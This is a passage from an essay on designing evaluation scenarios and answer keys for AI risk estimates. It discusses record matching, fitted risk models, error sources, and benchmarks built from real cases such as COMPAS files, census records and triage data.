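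Averages make ordinary cases look harder to match than they are, because patients cluster in a few common profiles. Half of the new patients in the validation had at least 192 matches. But even a large group shrinks quickly as the scenario gets more detailed. If half of the remaining patients share each new detail, the woman's 439 matches fall to 55 after three details and to less than one after nine. If 80 percent share each detail, 59 remain after nine. The unusual details that make a scenario interesting therefore reduce the number of matches fastest.

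### Matching on distance

When too few records match a scenario exactly, a designer can use near matches. Nearest-neighbor matching calculates the distance between the scenario and every record, then counts outcomes among the closest, say, 100. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each difference, such as whether two more years in business matter as much as one more late payment for the bakery. An attribute unrelated to default still adds to the distance and pushes out better matches, which is probably part of why the nearest-neighbor estimates in Dai and colleagues' simulated worlds stayed too high.

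*Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2006) studies estimates of a treatment's effect that compare each treated person with the most similar untreated people. A 2004 draft of the paper shows that, with *k* continuous attributes such as age or income, the typical distance to the nearest record shrinks in inverse proportion to the *k*th root of the number of records. Halving the distance therefore takes 2ᵏ times as many records, or twice as many with one attribute, 32 times as many with five and 1,024 times as many with ten.

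The bias from inexact matches can shrink just as slowly. Chance error halves whenever the number of records quadruples, however many attributes there are, so with more than two attributes the bias can become the larger error as the files grow. Yes-or-no attributes avoid this problem in very large files, because exact matches eventually turn up, but they can cause the same kind of bias in small ones. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, showed that under suitable conditions the estimator can still be as precise as any method in very large samples with up to three attributes. These results concern averages over many people, where mismatches in opposite directions partly cancel. Mismatches have less opportunity to cancel in an answer for one scenario.

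A designer can correct for part of the mismatch. *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators* (2024) describes a method, proposed by Abadie and Imbens in 2011, that uses a fitted model to estimate how much the differences between a case and its matches should affect the outcome. Suppose the 100 patients closest to a woman of 50 are 46 on average, and 1.2 percent of them had the syndrome. If the model predicts 1.5 percent for her and 1.1 percent for the 100 patients, the designer adds the 0.4-point difference to the 1.2 percent and uses 1.6 percent.

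### Matching on text

Scenarios are written in prose, and many records contain prose too, so the two can be matched by comparing their texts instead of their attributes. The usual tool is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The records whose lists are closest to the scenario's are its matches.

Embeddings handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 embedding models averaged 54 percent accuracy on a search task that depended on numerical details, where guessing would give 50 percent. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, similarity tracked the appearance of numbers more closely than their size. An embedding model could therefore place a $60,000 loan closer to a $600,000 loan than to a $59,000 one.

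Conditions described in similar words can also differ greatly in risk. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of sepsis and septic shock, which are closely related but have very different mortality. The paper compared three ways of finding similar patients for a system that predicts death and readmission. One used an embedding of a patient's whole sequence of visits. The other two divided the number of medical concepts two patients shared by the number of distinct concepts the two had between them, using either the last visit or the last two. Counting shared concepts over the last two visits led to the best predictions.

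Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct warning in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They asked a language model to predict death within 90 days of leaving hospital from the discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer. In one version, the model also saw the summaries and outcomes of the five patients that an embedding ranked as most similar, and in another it saw those of five random patients. The similar patients improved the area under the curve by only 0.006 over the random ones, a difference that chance could explain. A better embedding raised the advantage to 0.021, but the model still did best with no examples.

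This study tested how a language model uses similar patients. It did not test how well a count of those patients' outcomes predicts a patient's own outcome, but one result is relevant. For 48 percent of the test records, all five similar patients had the same outcome, nearly always survival. Judging by the death rates for each cancer, five random patients would all survive somewhat more than 40 percent of the time, so the original embedding seems to have grouped patients by outcome only slightly better than chance.

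In *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, Zelina and colleagues (2026) had three clinical experts help validate their similarity measures. Asking experts whether matches look similar is a weaker check than comparing outcomes, because two patients may seem alike to a doctor and still have very different chances of dying. An embedding is probably most useful for finding candidate records, which the designer then checks against explicit attributes.

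### Using a fitted risk model

The other option is to fit a statistical model to all the records and use it to estimate the scenario's probability. In a logistic regression, each attribute adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. Twenty yes-or-no attributes then require 21 numbers instead of more than a million separate rates, and every record helps to estimate them. In Zhan and colleagues' study, a logistic regression that used only word frequencies ranked patients better than the language model did when given five similar patients.

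Using a model requires an assumption about how attributes combine. If sweating is a warning sign only in older patients, a model that adds the same amount of risk for sweating at every age will be wrong for both young and old patients. Exact matching avoids this problem because it counts each combination separately, which is why Kline and colleagues tried it. A designer can let the model treat particular combinations differently, but each addition requires more data.

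A fitted model also gives a precise-looking answer for a combination of attributes that no record has. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend calculating an interval for each person's estimate. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, one published model gives a 59 percent chance of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 48 to 69 percent. Models that the researchers fitted to small simulated samples could give the same person almost any probability. Uncertainty is also greater for rare combinations of characteristics, which many invented scenarios have. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, found that this instability shows up as poor calibration in new data. A designer can measure the instability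 by refitting the model to several hundred random resamples of the records and seeing how much the scenario's answer changes.

Resampling doesn't show how the designer's own choices affect the answer. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* reports that individual estimates of heart disease risk changed considerably with the choice of predictors, the treatment of missing data and the allowances for time and place. The usual measures of accuracy for the whole population did not show this variation, so a designer should compare the answers from several reasonable models.

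*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* combines counting with a model. Its appendix describes a network of 22 variables for the diabetes scenarios, each depending directly on only a few others. The researchers counted how often each value of a variable occurred for each combination of the variables it depends on. A program then combined these frequencies to calculate the probability for a given description. This uses the records more efficiently than requiring all the attributes to match at once, but the answer depends on whether the researchers connected the right variables.

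### Sampling error and variation inside the matched group

The matching error has five sources: too few records, variation inside the matched group, details that no record contains, population shift and faulty outcomes. The error from having too few records is the easiest to estimate, using the Wilson interval for a count or resampling for a fitted model.

A fixed minimum number of matches may not be enough. A group of 50 with no cases is compatible with an underlying rate of up to 7 percent, and the upper limit falls below 2 percent only with about 190 matches and no cases. The lowest frequencies in a large table also tend to be too low, because the groups that look safest include some that had few cases by chance. In Kline and colleagues' lowest band, four common profiles with matched frequencies of about 0 or 1 percent covered 896 of the 1,670 patients, yet 1.7 percent of the whole band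 had the syndrome. Shrinking each group's frequency toward that of a broader class reduces this error.

Even a group of thousands can give the wrong answer if its members differ in ways that the scenario specifies. The matched woman is 41, but her group runs from 39 to 50. Her own risk is probably below the group's average, while that of a 50-year-old is probably above it. The effect of the age bands is clearest in patients who have none of the other warning signs:

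| Patients | Aged 39–50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, neither white nor Asian | 1% | 5% |
| Women, white or Asian | 1% | 6% |
| Men, neither white nor Asian | 1% | 10% |
| Men, white or Asian | 4% | 12% |

If the scenario's author changes the woman's age from 50 to 51, the correct answer jumps from 1 to 5 percent. Like the heart-rate cutoff in the Geneva score, this jump is artificial, and a model that gives both women 2 or 3 percent may be closer to the truth than the answer key. Treating age as a number removes the jump. If the typical patient is 45 in the younger group and 65 in the older one, and the log-odds rise steadily between those ages, the answer is about 1.5 percent at 50 and 1.6 percent at 51.

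Other differences come from recorded facts that the match ignores. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Of the 1,670 patients with estimates below 2 percent, 1,605 had a normal first troponin result, and 16 of these (1.0 percent) had the syndrome. Of the other 65, 12 (18 percent) had it. Kline and colleagues left troponin out because they wanted the probability before any blood test. But if a scenario mentions a raised troponin level, the matched frequency will be far too low.

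To look for such problems, a designer can split the matched group by each recorded fact that the scenario mentions and compare the rates. The woman's group has only four cases, too few to split usefully. The designer can instead estimate the effect of the extra fact in a broader group and apply it to the matched frequency, provided the effect is likely to be similar in both groups.

### Details that no record contains

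If the records have no field for a detail, the designer can't split the group by it, but the group's overall rate still limits how much the detail could matter. Manski (2018) analyzes this problem in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*. A doctor may know how often patients with some characteristics fall ill, but not the rate among those who also have one further characteristic. The overall rate and the share of patients with the further characteristic together limit what that unknown rate could be.

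The bakery's class has 400 loans and 32 defaults, or 8 percent. Suppose a small survey suggests that 20 percent of such owners, or about 80, had previously run a similar business. The records alone don't show how many of the 32 defaults were theirs. It could be none or all of them, so the default rate for experienced owners could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent.

That range is too wide to be very useful, but reasonable assumptions narrow it. If experience doesn't make default more likely, the rate for experienced owners is at most 8 percent. If experience cuts the risk by no more than half, their rate is at least 4.4 percent, because 80 experienced owners at 4.4 percent and 320 others at 8.9 percent give 32 defaults. An answer key could then use 4.4 to 8 percent and state both assumptions.

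The limits are tighter when the detail is more common. If 60 percent of owners had the experience, the upper limit without any assumptions would be 13 percent instead of 40. Several unrecorded details together are harder to handle, because the relevant share is that of owners who have all of them. If the lender kept its loan officers' written reports, reading those for the 32 defaults and a sample of the other loans might replace the assumptions with a rough count.

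### Population shift

The syndrome affected 15.8 percent of patients in the original database but only 8.5 percent in the validation. The new hospitals may have seen more patients with low-risk profiles, in which case the frequency for each profile still holds. But if patients with the same profile were less likely to have the syndrome, every matched answer is too high.

If the whole drop had occurred within profiles, each patient's odds would have fallen by about half. The woman's answer would be 0.45 percent instead of 0.9, and a similar woman over 50 would have 2.5 percent instead of 5. The validation results don't support a correction this large. The observed rates stayed within the estimated bands, and in the lowest band they were probably higher than the matched frequencies. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a different mix of patients. Part of the drop occurred because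 the researchers separately analyzed patients with ST elevation, an ECG sign of a major heart attack. Including them would raise the validation rate from 8.5 to 10.3 percent.

Those excluded patients also show where the method fails. ST elevation was not one of the eight attributes, so the program estimated a probability of the syndrome below 2 percent for 78 of the 713 patients who had ST elevation. Four of those 78, or 5.1 percent, had the syndrome.

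Differences between places can be large even within one health system. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* covers 3.6 million patients at 392 British sites. For patients with a 10 percent risk of heart disease or stroke under a standard formula, estimates ranged from 7.2 to 13.7 percent when the model let risk vary by site. Random variation explained only a small part of this range.

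A designer with records from several places or years can estimate the likely shift in the same way, by calculating the matched frequency separately for each. The best check is to compare predicted and observed rates within similar profiles, using a small set of recent records from the population the scenario describes. Comparing only the overall rates (15.8 and 8.5 percent) would have led to a harmful correction here. If the scenario doesn't say where or when it takes place, the answer's margin of error should include the spread between places and years.

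### Errors in the recorded outcome

The last part of the matching error arises when records don't show what happened. Kline and colleagues lost contact with 271 patients before 30 days and knew of no event in any of them, so they excluded them from the validation. The overall rate was 8.2 percent if none of these patients had the syndrome and 11.9 percent if all of them did. The true rate is probably near the lower figure, but only the full range requires no assumption about the missing outcomes.

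False diagnoses matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose doctors miss 10 percent of true cases and wrongly diagnose the syndrome in 0.5 percent of people who don't have it. About two of the four cases recorded among the 439 women would then be false, and the true rate would be just under 0.5 percent. The designer could estimate both error rates by having specialists recheck a sample of records, including some without the diagnosis.

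Sometimes the records are accurate but measure a different outcome from the one in the question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* asks models whether a person has diabetes or prediabetes, but the survey behind its answer key asked people whether a doctor had told them they had either condition. If a quarter of those affected don't know it, a recorded rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true rate of 27 percent. A well-informed model would then lose points for answering the question as written.

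The heart study's definition of the outcome has a similar weakness because it counts artery procedures, which depend partly on what doctors decide to offer. Among men aged 39 to 50 without other warning signs, the matched frequency was 4 percent for white or Asian patients and 1 percent for others. The men may have differed in risk, but unequal access to treatment could produce the same pattern. The article also gives two time limits, 30 days in its definition of the outcome and 45 days in the caption to the woman's example, and more events occur in the longer period. The question in a scenario should use the same definition and time limit as the records.

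### Combining the errors

The designer can combine these errors, which don't simply add up, by drawing a plausible value for each, calculating the resulting answer and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the answers is the range for the key. For the woman with chest pain, suppose population shift could have changed her odds by a factor of 0.5 to 2. Combined with the sampling error, this gives a range of about 0.25 to 3 percent, compared with 0.35 to 2.3 percent from sampling error alone.

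More records would narrow only the part of this range that comes from sampling. The range is narrow enough to show that an estimate of 17 percent for the woman is far too high, but not whether her risk is below 2 percent. A designer who wants to ask that question needs more matching records or a patient whose risk is further from 2 percent.

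## Writing scenarios from the records themselves

Part of the matching error arises because the designer writes the scenario first and includes details that the records may lack, such as the bakery's unsigned contract. A designer can avoid this by starting from the records and using only what they contain. A scenario for the same loan might then read: "A food business with six employees has traded for four years. It has one late payment in its credit history and wants $60,000 for equipment." Each detail comes from a field in the records, so the designer can count loans that match on everything the reader sees. The answer can still be wrong if there are too few matching loans, the population has shifted or outcomes were recorded wrongly. The designer also can no longer ask about an unsigned contract.

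Researchers have started from real cases in four main ways. The designs differ in which parts of the test are real: the text, the answer, and the case mix (how common each kind of case is in the test).

| Design | Text | Case mix | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single record turned into text | Follows the record's fields | Real, if the designer samples at random | What happened to that person |
| Statistic for a filtered group | Describes a group | Depends on the designer's program | Average over real records |
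| Composite case | A language model's prose | Roughly real, after weighting | Recommendation of triage software |
| Patient's own description | Real | Real posts, adjusted to quotas | Physicians' verdict |

### A single record with its own outcome

The best-known example concerns criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and some US courts use it in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. The researchers turned 1,000 real case files into short paragraphs that gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offenses. Each of 400 online participants read 50 paragraphs and said whether the defendant would commit another crime within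 two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A simple formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137.

If 135 further features add almost nothing to the formula's accuracy, 65 percent may be close to the best anyone could do with these files, although it looks like a poor score. Accuracy against single outcomes doesn't show what the best possible score is. The answer key also didn't quite match the question, because participants predicted crimes while the files recorded arrests.

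In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published later in 2018, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the paragraphs had made the task too easy. Nearly every fact in them was a known predictor of reoffending, whereas a judge also has to read about family, health, money and the victim's views. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do.

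Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. Participants again did about as well as COMPAS at predicting any new arrest, even without feedback. When the outcome was rarer, they did worse than COMPAS, especially without feedback:

| Outcome | Share of defendants | Participants with feedback | Participants without feedback | COMPAS |
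|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% correct | 62% correct | 65% correct |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% correct | 60% correct | 89% correct |

Anyone who always answered "no" to the question about violent crime would also have scored 89 percent. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare the outcome was.

Lin and colleagues also used two other sets of records to add ten facts to each description, on subjects such as education and work. They wrote a fixed phrase for each recorded score, so that a substance abuse score of 3 became "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work". A regression model ranked people better with the extra facts, but participants improved little or not at all. In one of these datasets, the half of the people whom participants considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who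 later went back to prison, compared with 80 percent for the model's riskiest half. Whether people can match an algorithm therefore depends partly on which fields the researchers turn into text. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also reports that people sometimes match algorithms and sometimes do worse, with considerably poorer accuracy in studies that gave no immediate feedback.

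The Broward County files are still in use. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses the 20,000 human judgments to study ways of combining people with algorithms. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) turns the records into 300 vignettes with real charges, ages and numbers of earlier offenses, then counts how often changing details such as the defendant's name changes a model's verdict. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict more often on these vignettes than a pool of 11 models did on invented criminal cases. The paper suggests that real cases carry more complex social signals, but the difference could equally come from the models. Running GPT-5.2 on both sets would separate the two explanations. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) uses richer data from a long-running survey and asks language models to predict whether young offenders will be arrested again within three years.

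Survey records can supply far more cases. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a software package that turns US census records into text, with one short line for each field. Its prompts have two features worth copying. The prompts state that the person took part in a survey of US residents in 2018, because a probability that is right for one population may be wrong for another. They also take the question's wording from the census questionnaire, so the question and the recorded answer concern the same thing.

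The main task was to judge from ten facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With 160,000 test records, luck in individual outcomes hardly matters. Most of the 17 language models ranked people by income better than a simple regression trained on 1.5 million records, but many of their probabilities were poor. Cruz and colleagues first calculated each probability from how likely the model was to answer "A" rather than "B". The published accuracies imply that about 37 percent of people earned more than $50,000. A forecaster who gave everyone a 37 percent chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, and eight of the 17 models did worse.

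Asking for a number usually helped the instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o mini's Brier score fell from 0.24 to 0.16, while the best conventional model scored 0.13. All these language models are now old, but researchers still take probabilities from answer words. Zhan and colleagues did this to estimate the risk of death in their study of discharge summaries, and they warn that the result is not a calibrated risk.

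A designer who wants exact probabilities can keep the real records and replace their outcomes. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does this in a check called a plasmode simulation, which assigns a known risk to patients with real characteristics. The mix of patients stays real, but the correct answers are invented, as they are in Dai and colleagues' simulated worlds.

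### Averages over filtered records

Another approach is to ask about a group instead of a person. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, built a benchmark from three datasets: a US health survey, a database of company finances and a collection of job listings. Their program writes the questions in four steps:

1. It chooses up to three conditions at random, such as having diabetes and taking medication for depression.
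2. It keeps the rows that meet the conditions and starts again if too few remain.
3. It calculates an average for those rows, such as mean weight, and the standard error of that average.
4. It keeps the question only if this average differs from the average for the whole dataset by more than a set threshold and by more than one standard error. The paper gives the threshold as 5 percent.

The program produced 178 quantities: 74 about health, 61 about companies and 43 about jobs. All but 19 have at least one condition. Random combinations are unlikely to appear in print, so a model can't have read most of the answers. The questions match the records exactly because each question describes the reference class itself. For a yes-or-no outcome, a designer can turn such a question into a scenario by asking about one person drawn at random from the group.

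Models answered with a probability distribution instead of a single number. Renda and colleagues compared the center of each distribution with an estimate based on five random rows from the same group, and found the two about equally accurate. This is a low standard. If 8 percent of the firms in a group default, a random sample of five will include no defaults about two-thirds of the time, and the benchmark's formula for proportions would then give an estimate of 14 percent.

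The result also varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-row estimate on 74 percent of the health questions, 51 percent of the company questions and 37 percent of the job questions. Against the 30-row estimate, the figures were 38, 51 and 9 percent. The company figure probably stayed the same because a few very large companies dominate averages such as total funding, so 30 rows may be little better than five. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the five-row figure is weak evidence about current models.

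The fourth step selects partly on noise. If a condition has no real effect, the average for the rows that meet it will still differ from the true average by more than one standard error about 32 percent of the time. Such groups that pass the test will be off by about 1.5 standard errors on average. For 100 loans with a true default rate of 8 percent, one standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the answer key would typically be about 4 or 12 percent, and a model that correctly answered 8 percent would lose points.

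The 5 percent threshold prevents this for some quantities. If adults weigh 80 kg on average with a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average for 100 people has a standard error of 2 kg. The threshold is 4 kg, or two standard errors, so only about 5 percent of irrelevant conditions would pass. With 400 people, almost none would. But the default rate is 8 percent, which makes the threshold only 0.4 percentage points, so it has almost no effect. The threshold is also weak for quantities that vary enormously, such as company funding.

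Renda and colleagues acknowledge that their answers contain sampling error. A designer could remove the selection effect by choosing the groups with one half of the rows and calculating the answers from the other half. The program also discards questions where the conditions make little difference, and splitting the rows would not fix that. Without such questions, a test can't detect a model that treats every detail as important.

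*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses similar questions, such as how likely a 16-year-old is to have ever used marijuana. When a question has few conditions, it gets the answer by counting rows. When there are many, it fits a statistical model and takes each answer from a version fitted without the row in question. This gives answers for detailed descriptions, but those answers depend on the fitted model.

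### Composite cases

A health service may record millions of contacts, too many for doctors to review one by one. In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) condensed a year of contacts with Germany's medical on-call service into 514 vignettes. Patients use the service for problems that seem urgent but not life-threatening. They answer a structured questionnaire online, by phone or in person, and rule-based software recommends how soon they need treatment and where.

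The researchers drew a random sample of 50,000 from about 3.2 million assessments. They converted the questions and answers into text embeddings and grouped similar assessments into 593 clusters. They kept the 498 clusters with at least 30 assessments, plus 16 smaller ones that consisted entirely of emergencies. Together these covered 96.8 percent of the sample. For each cluster, a program started with the real assessment closest to the center, changed answers to bring it closer still, and then filled in answers to further questions. GPT-4.1 turned the result into prose.

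Each vignette's weight is the number of assessments in its cluster, which averages 94. A symptom checker's error on a vignette with a weight of 300 counts ten times as much as an error on one with a weight of 30. A designer can therefore estimate what share of real contacts the tool would misjudge, which isn't possible with an ordinary set of vignettes.

The weighted vignettes still differ from the sample in several ways:

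| Characteristic | Sample | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Aged 14 to 49 | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Needs treatment as soon as possible | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Does not need treatment within 24 hours | 14.0% | 7.7% |

The differences arise because each cluster produces only one patient. A cluster of 57 women and 43 men with the same complaint will usually produce a woman, who then represents all 100. Changing the patient's sex altered the software's recommendation for only three vignettes, so the sex imbalance may do little harm when testing similar software. The shortage of non-urgent cases is more serious. If a tool sends many non-urgent patients to a doctor too soon, the weighted vignettes could show only about half of those errors. Drawing one real assessment at random from each cluster would reproduce the mix of patients on average, although some of those drawn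 would be unusual for their cluster.

Writing scenarios from the records would also ensure that every patient had existed. In 388 of the 514 vignettes, the final combination of answers came from the program, so the scenario is no longer guaranteed to match any one record. Seidel and colleagues warn that a composite may combine features that rarely occur together. In a preliminary review, medical experts found contradictory timelines in some vignettes.

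The researchers ran each composite through the same triage software to see whether it resembled its cluster. The rank correlation between a composite's urgency and the average urgency in its cluster was 0.78. (According to the abstract, the comparison was with the cluster's majority recommendation.) This is reasonably good agreement, but both urgencies come from the software's recommendations. The assessments don't record what was wrong with the patients or what happened to them. If the software underestimates the danger of some complaint, the original assessments and the composite will both contain the error.

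Across the clusters, about 29 percent of assessments had a different urgency from the most common one in their cluster. Because the software follows fixed rules, these differences mostly reflect different answers to its questions rather than uncertainty about one patient's future, so the shares within a cluster don't work well as probabilities. Seidel and colleagues instead plan to create an expert-panel key by having five medical experts review the vignettes and agree on the answers.

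Linking the assessments to later hospital records would give the rates of real outcomes, such as hospital admission within a week. The clusters in the sample are too small to measure rates of rare outcomes, but the researchers also matched 90.1 percent of the full year's assessments to at least one vignette. That is an average of about 5,500 assessments per vignette, enough to measure a 2 percent admission rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

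### Descriptions that patients wrote

The idea of drawing test cases from real situations goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He argued that people infer what they can't observe from cues that are only loosely related to it. The cues are related to one another, and an experimenter who varies them independently removes those relationships. For example, chest pain and breathlessness most likely indicate a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A test that pairs every age with every symptom contains many combinations that people rarely see, so it may reward different habits of judgment from those that work in real life.

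Brunswik's alternative, representative design, samples cases from the situations the results should apply to. Its drawback is that the features of these cases vary together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one detail the way the ChatGPT Health test did.

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, applied the idea to symptom checkers. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks on a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and physicians reply. They drew posts at random and rejected those that didn't suit the test, such as posts about symptoms a doctor had already diagnosed. Quotas kept the mix of complaints close to what people enter into symptom checkers. After reviewing 526 posts, they had 45 vignettes. They corrected typing errors and standardized units but otherwise left the text unchanged. Two physicians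 then decided how urgent each case was.

Kopka and colleagues compared results on these vignettes with results on the 45 from Semigran and colleagues' 2015 study. Accuracy hardly changed for laypeople, but it rose by 10 points for language models and 19 points for symptom checkers. Part of the reason is the case mix. The old set is split evenly between emergencies, ordinary doctor's visits and self-care, while the new one has 2, 30 and 13 cases of each. The middle column below shows the accuracy that each group would have had on the old vignettes if they had come in the new proportions:

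| Group | Old vignettes | Old vignettes, new proportions | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

The new proportions account for nearly all of the language models' improvement. These models usually recommended an ordinary doctor's visit, which is the correct answer for two-thirds of the new cases. For symptom checkers, the proportions account for only 3 of the 19 points. The patients' own wording may have helped, but the results on the old vignettes came from the 2020 test, so the apps had also had three years to improve.

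The rankings changed too. Among 12 symptom checkers, Drugs.com fell from first place to joint seventh, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. Kopka and colleagues conclude that the choice of vignettes could lead a health service to choose a different app. It could, but with only 45 vignettes an app's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so some changes in rank would be likely between any two sets of that size. Among the language models, Llama 2 rose from fifth to second, but the standard deviation of the five models' accuracy was only 2.5 points, or about one vignette.

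The new vignettes use the wording of real posts but don't include what later happened to the people who wrote them. In Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, 22 OpenAI models answered each vignette ten times. The newest was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. The best, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time, while recommending an ordinary doctor's visit for everyone would have been right 67 percent of the time. For three of the 13 self-care cases, no model gave the physicians' answer even once. The models may all be too cautious, or the two physicians may have been too relaxed about those three cases. The study can't settle the question without those outcomes.

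### What rewriting adds and drops

Text that follows a record's fields is accurate but stiff. One person in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* has health coverage, has exercised in the past 30 days and has no history of stroke. A language model can turn such a list into natural prose, but it may add, change or omit facts. The answer was calculated for the original list, so it may then not fit the new text.

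Some additions come from the designer's own instructions. Seidel and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to use only the answers it received, but also to convert ranges into specific values to make the patients more realistic. The age group 14 to 49 could become a boy of 15 or a man of 48. If the complaint is chest pain, doctors will rightly treat these patients differently, although both come from the same record. To avoid this, a designer can leave the range in the text or calculate the answer for a narrower group.

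Other additions are harder to notice. If the model describes the food business as "a thriving family bakery", it adds that the business is doing well and that a family owns it, neither of which is in the file. Even a name may suggest a defendant's sex or race, which is why *When Names Change Verdicts* swaps names to look for bias.

Seidel and colleagues checked 50 of their vignettes against the 761 underlying answers and found one invented statement, four distorted ones and 24 omissions. In 21 of the omissions, GPT-4.1 had left out the answer about whether there was an acute threat to life, probably because the instructions also told it not to make assessments. The other eight errors amount to about 1 percent of the answers, but they could affect up to eight of the 50 vignettes, or 16 percent. Finding one vignette with an invented statement among 50 is compatible with there being 2 to 54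 in the full set of 514. Three of the study's authors divided the checking among themselves, so nobody measured how many errors a second reader would have found.

*EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a larger project that automates some of the checking. It used a language model to build 960,067 questions from hospital records. The model looks for relations between recorded events, such as insulin as the treatment for a patient's high blood sugar. A program then searches medical knowledge bases for evidence of the relation and removes supposedly wrong answer options that might also be right. This process can catch medically false relations, but it can't confirm that a particular patient received insulin for high blood sugar, because the structured records list diagnoses and prescriptions without linking them. It may also remove unusual treatments that really took place, which would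 make the test closer to textbook medicine than the records are.

The most direct way to check a rewritten scenario is to have someone who hasn't seen the record fill in the original fields from the text. The designer then compares the two versions to find anything the rewriting omitted or distorted. To find additions, the reader also lists every statement that fits none of the fields. When the answer comes from software or a formula, as in the German study, the designer can enter the recovered values and see whether the answer changes. An error that leaves the answer unchanged may still mislead a reader, but it is less urgent to fix.

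The wording can also reveal the outcome. If the rewriting model is told that a firm defaulted, it may describe the owner as "struggling" without stating anything false. The designer should therefore never give it the outcome. To check the text, the designer can fit one simple statistical model to the fields and another to the words of the rewritten text, then compare how well they predict the outcome in cases that were not used to fit either model. If the words predict the outcome clearly better than the fields do, the text probably contains information that the fields lack.

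Finally, the designer can give the same AI model both the plain list and the prose, and start by reading the scenarios where its answers differ. These differences don't show which version is better, since a change of format alone can alter a model's answers, as it did with Claude and the blood-clot rule. Reading a sample is rarely enough by itself, because finding no errors in 50 scenarios is still compatible with errors in 7 percent of the full set. The designer should also use an automatic check in every scenario for the few facts that determine the answer, such as the number of late payments.

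## Forecasting questions about invented events

A lender has many loans on file, and in ordinary times most borrowers repay or default independently. Forecasting questions often concern rarer events, such as a coup, a bank failure or a large overrun on a building project. These events have fewer precedents, which are often connected, because one coup may encourage another and a panic can bring down many banks at once.

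Even a large set of records may contain little evidence about such events. In a made-up example, a regulator has ten years of records on 5,000 banks, of which 300 failed, 250 of them in two crisis years. The average failure rate is 0.6 percent a year, which looks precise because it comes from about 50,000 bank-years. But the rate was 2.5 percent in the crisis years and about 0.1 percent in the others. The answer for an invented bank depends mostly on whether a crisis is coming, and the records contain only one or two crises.

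### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, asked why people so often underestimate how long their projects will take. Planners think about the parts of their own project. Each possible delay is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. Kahneman and Tversky recommended that planners also ask how long such projects usually take, an approach now known as the outside view.

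Kahneman and Tversky's procedure combines the class average with an expert's intuitive estimate. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates the range of outcomes in it and then makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The expert also judges how well such details predict outcomes. The less predictive they are, the closer the estimate is moved to the class average. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, but an expert expects one manuscript to sell 12,000. The expert also expects to pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where pure guessing scores zero. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

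By this formula, the class average is the best forecast only when predictability is zero, meaning that the details don't help predict the outcome. Using the base rate as the correct answer for every scenario means assuming that predictability is always zero.

Project planners have adopted a simpler version called reference class forecasting, in which they set a project's contingency from the cost overruns of similar projects. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes its first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh, and reviews 70 years of cost data from transport projects. Planners can compare very different projects by using the percentage overrun instead of the cost, as Kahneman and Tversky had suggested. According to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the traditional alternative is a fixed allowance,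 often 10 percent of the estimated cost.

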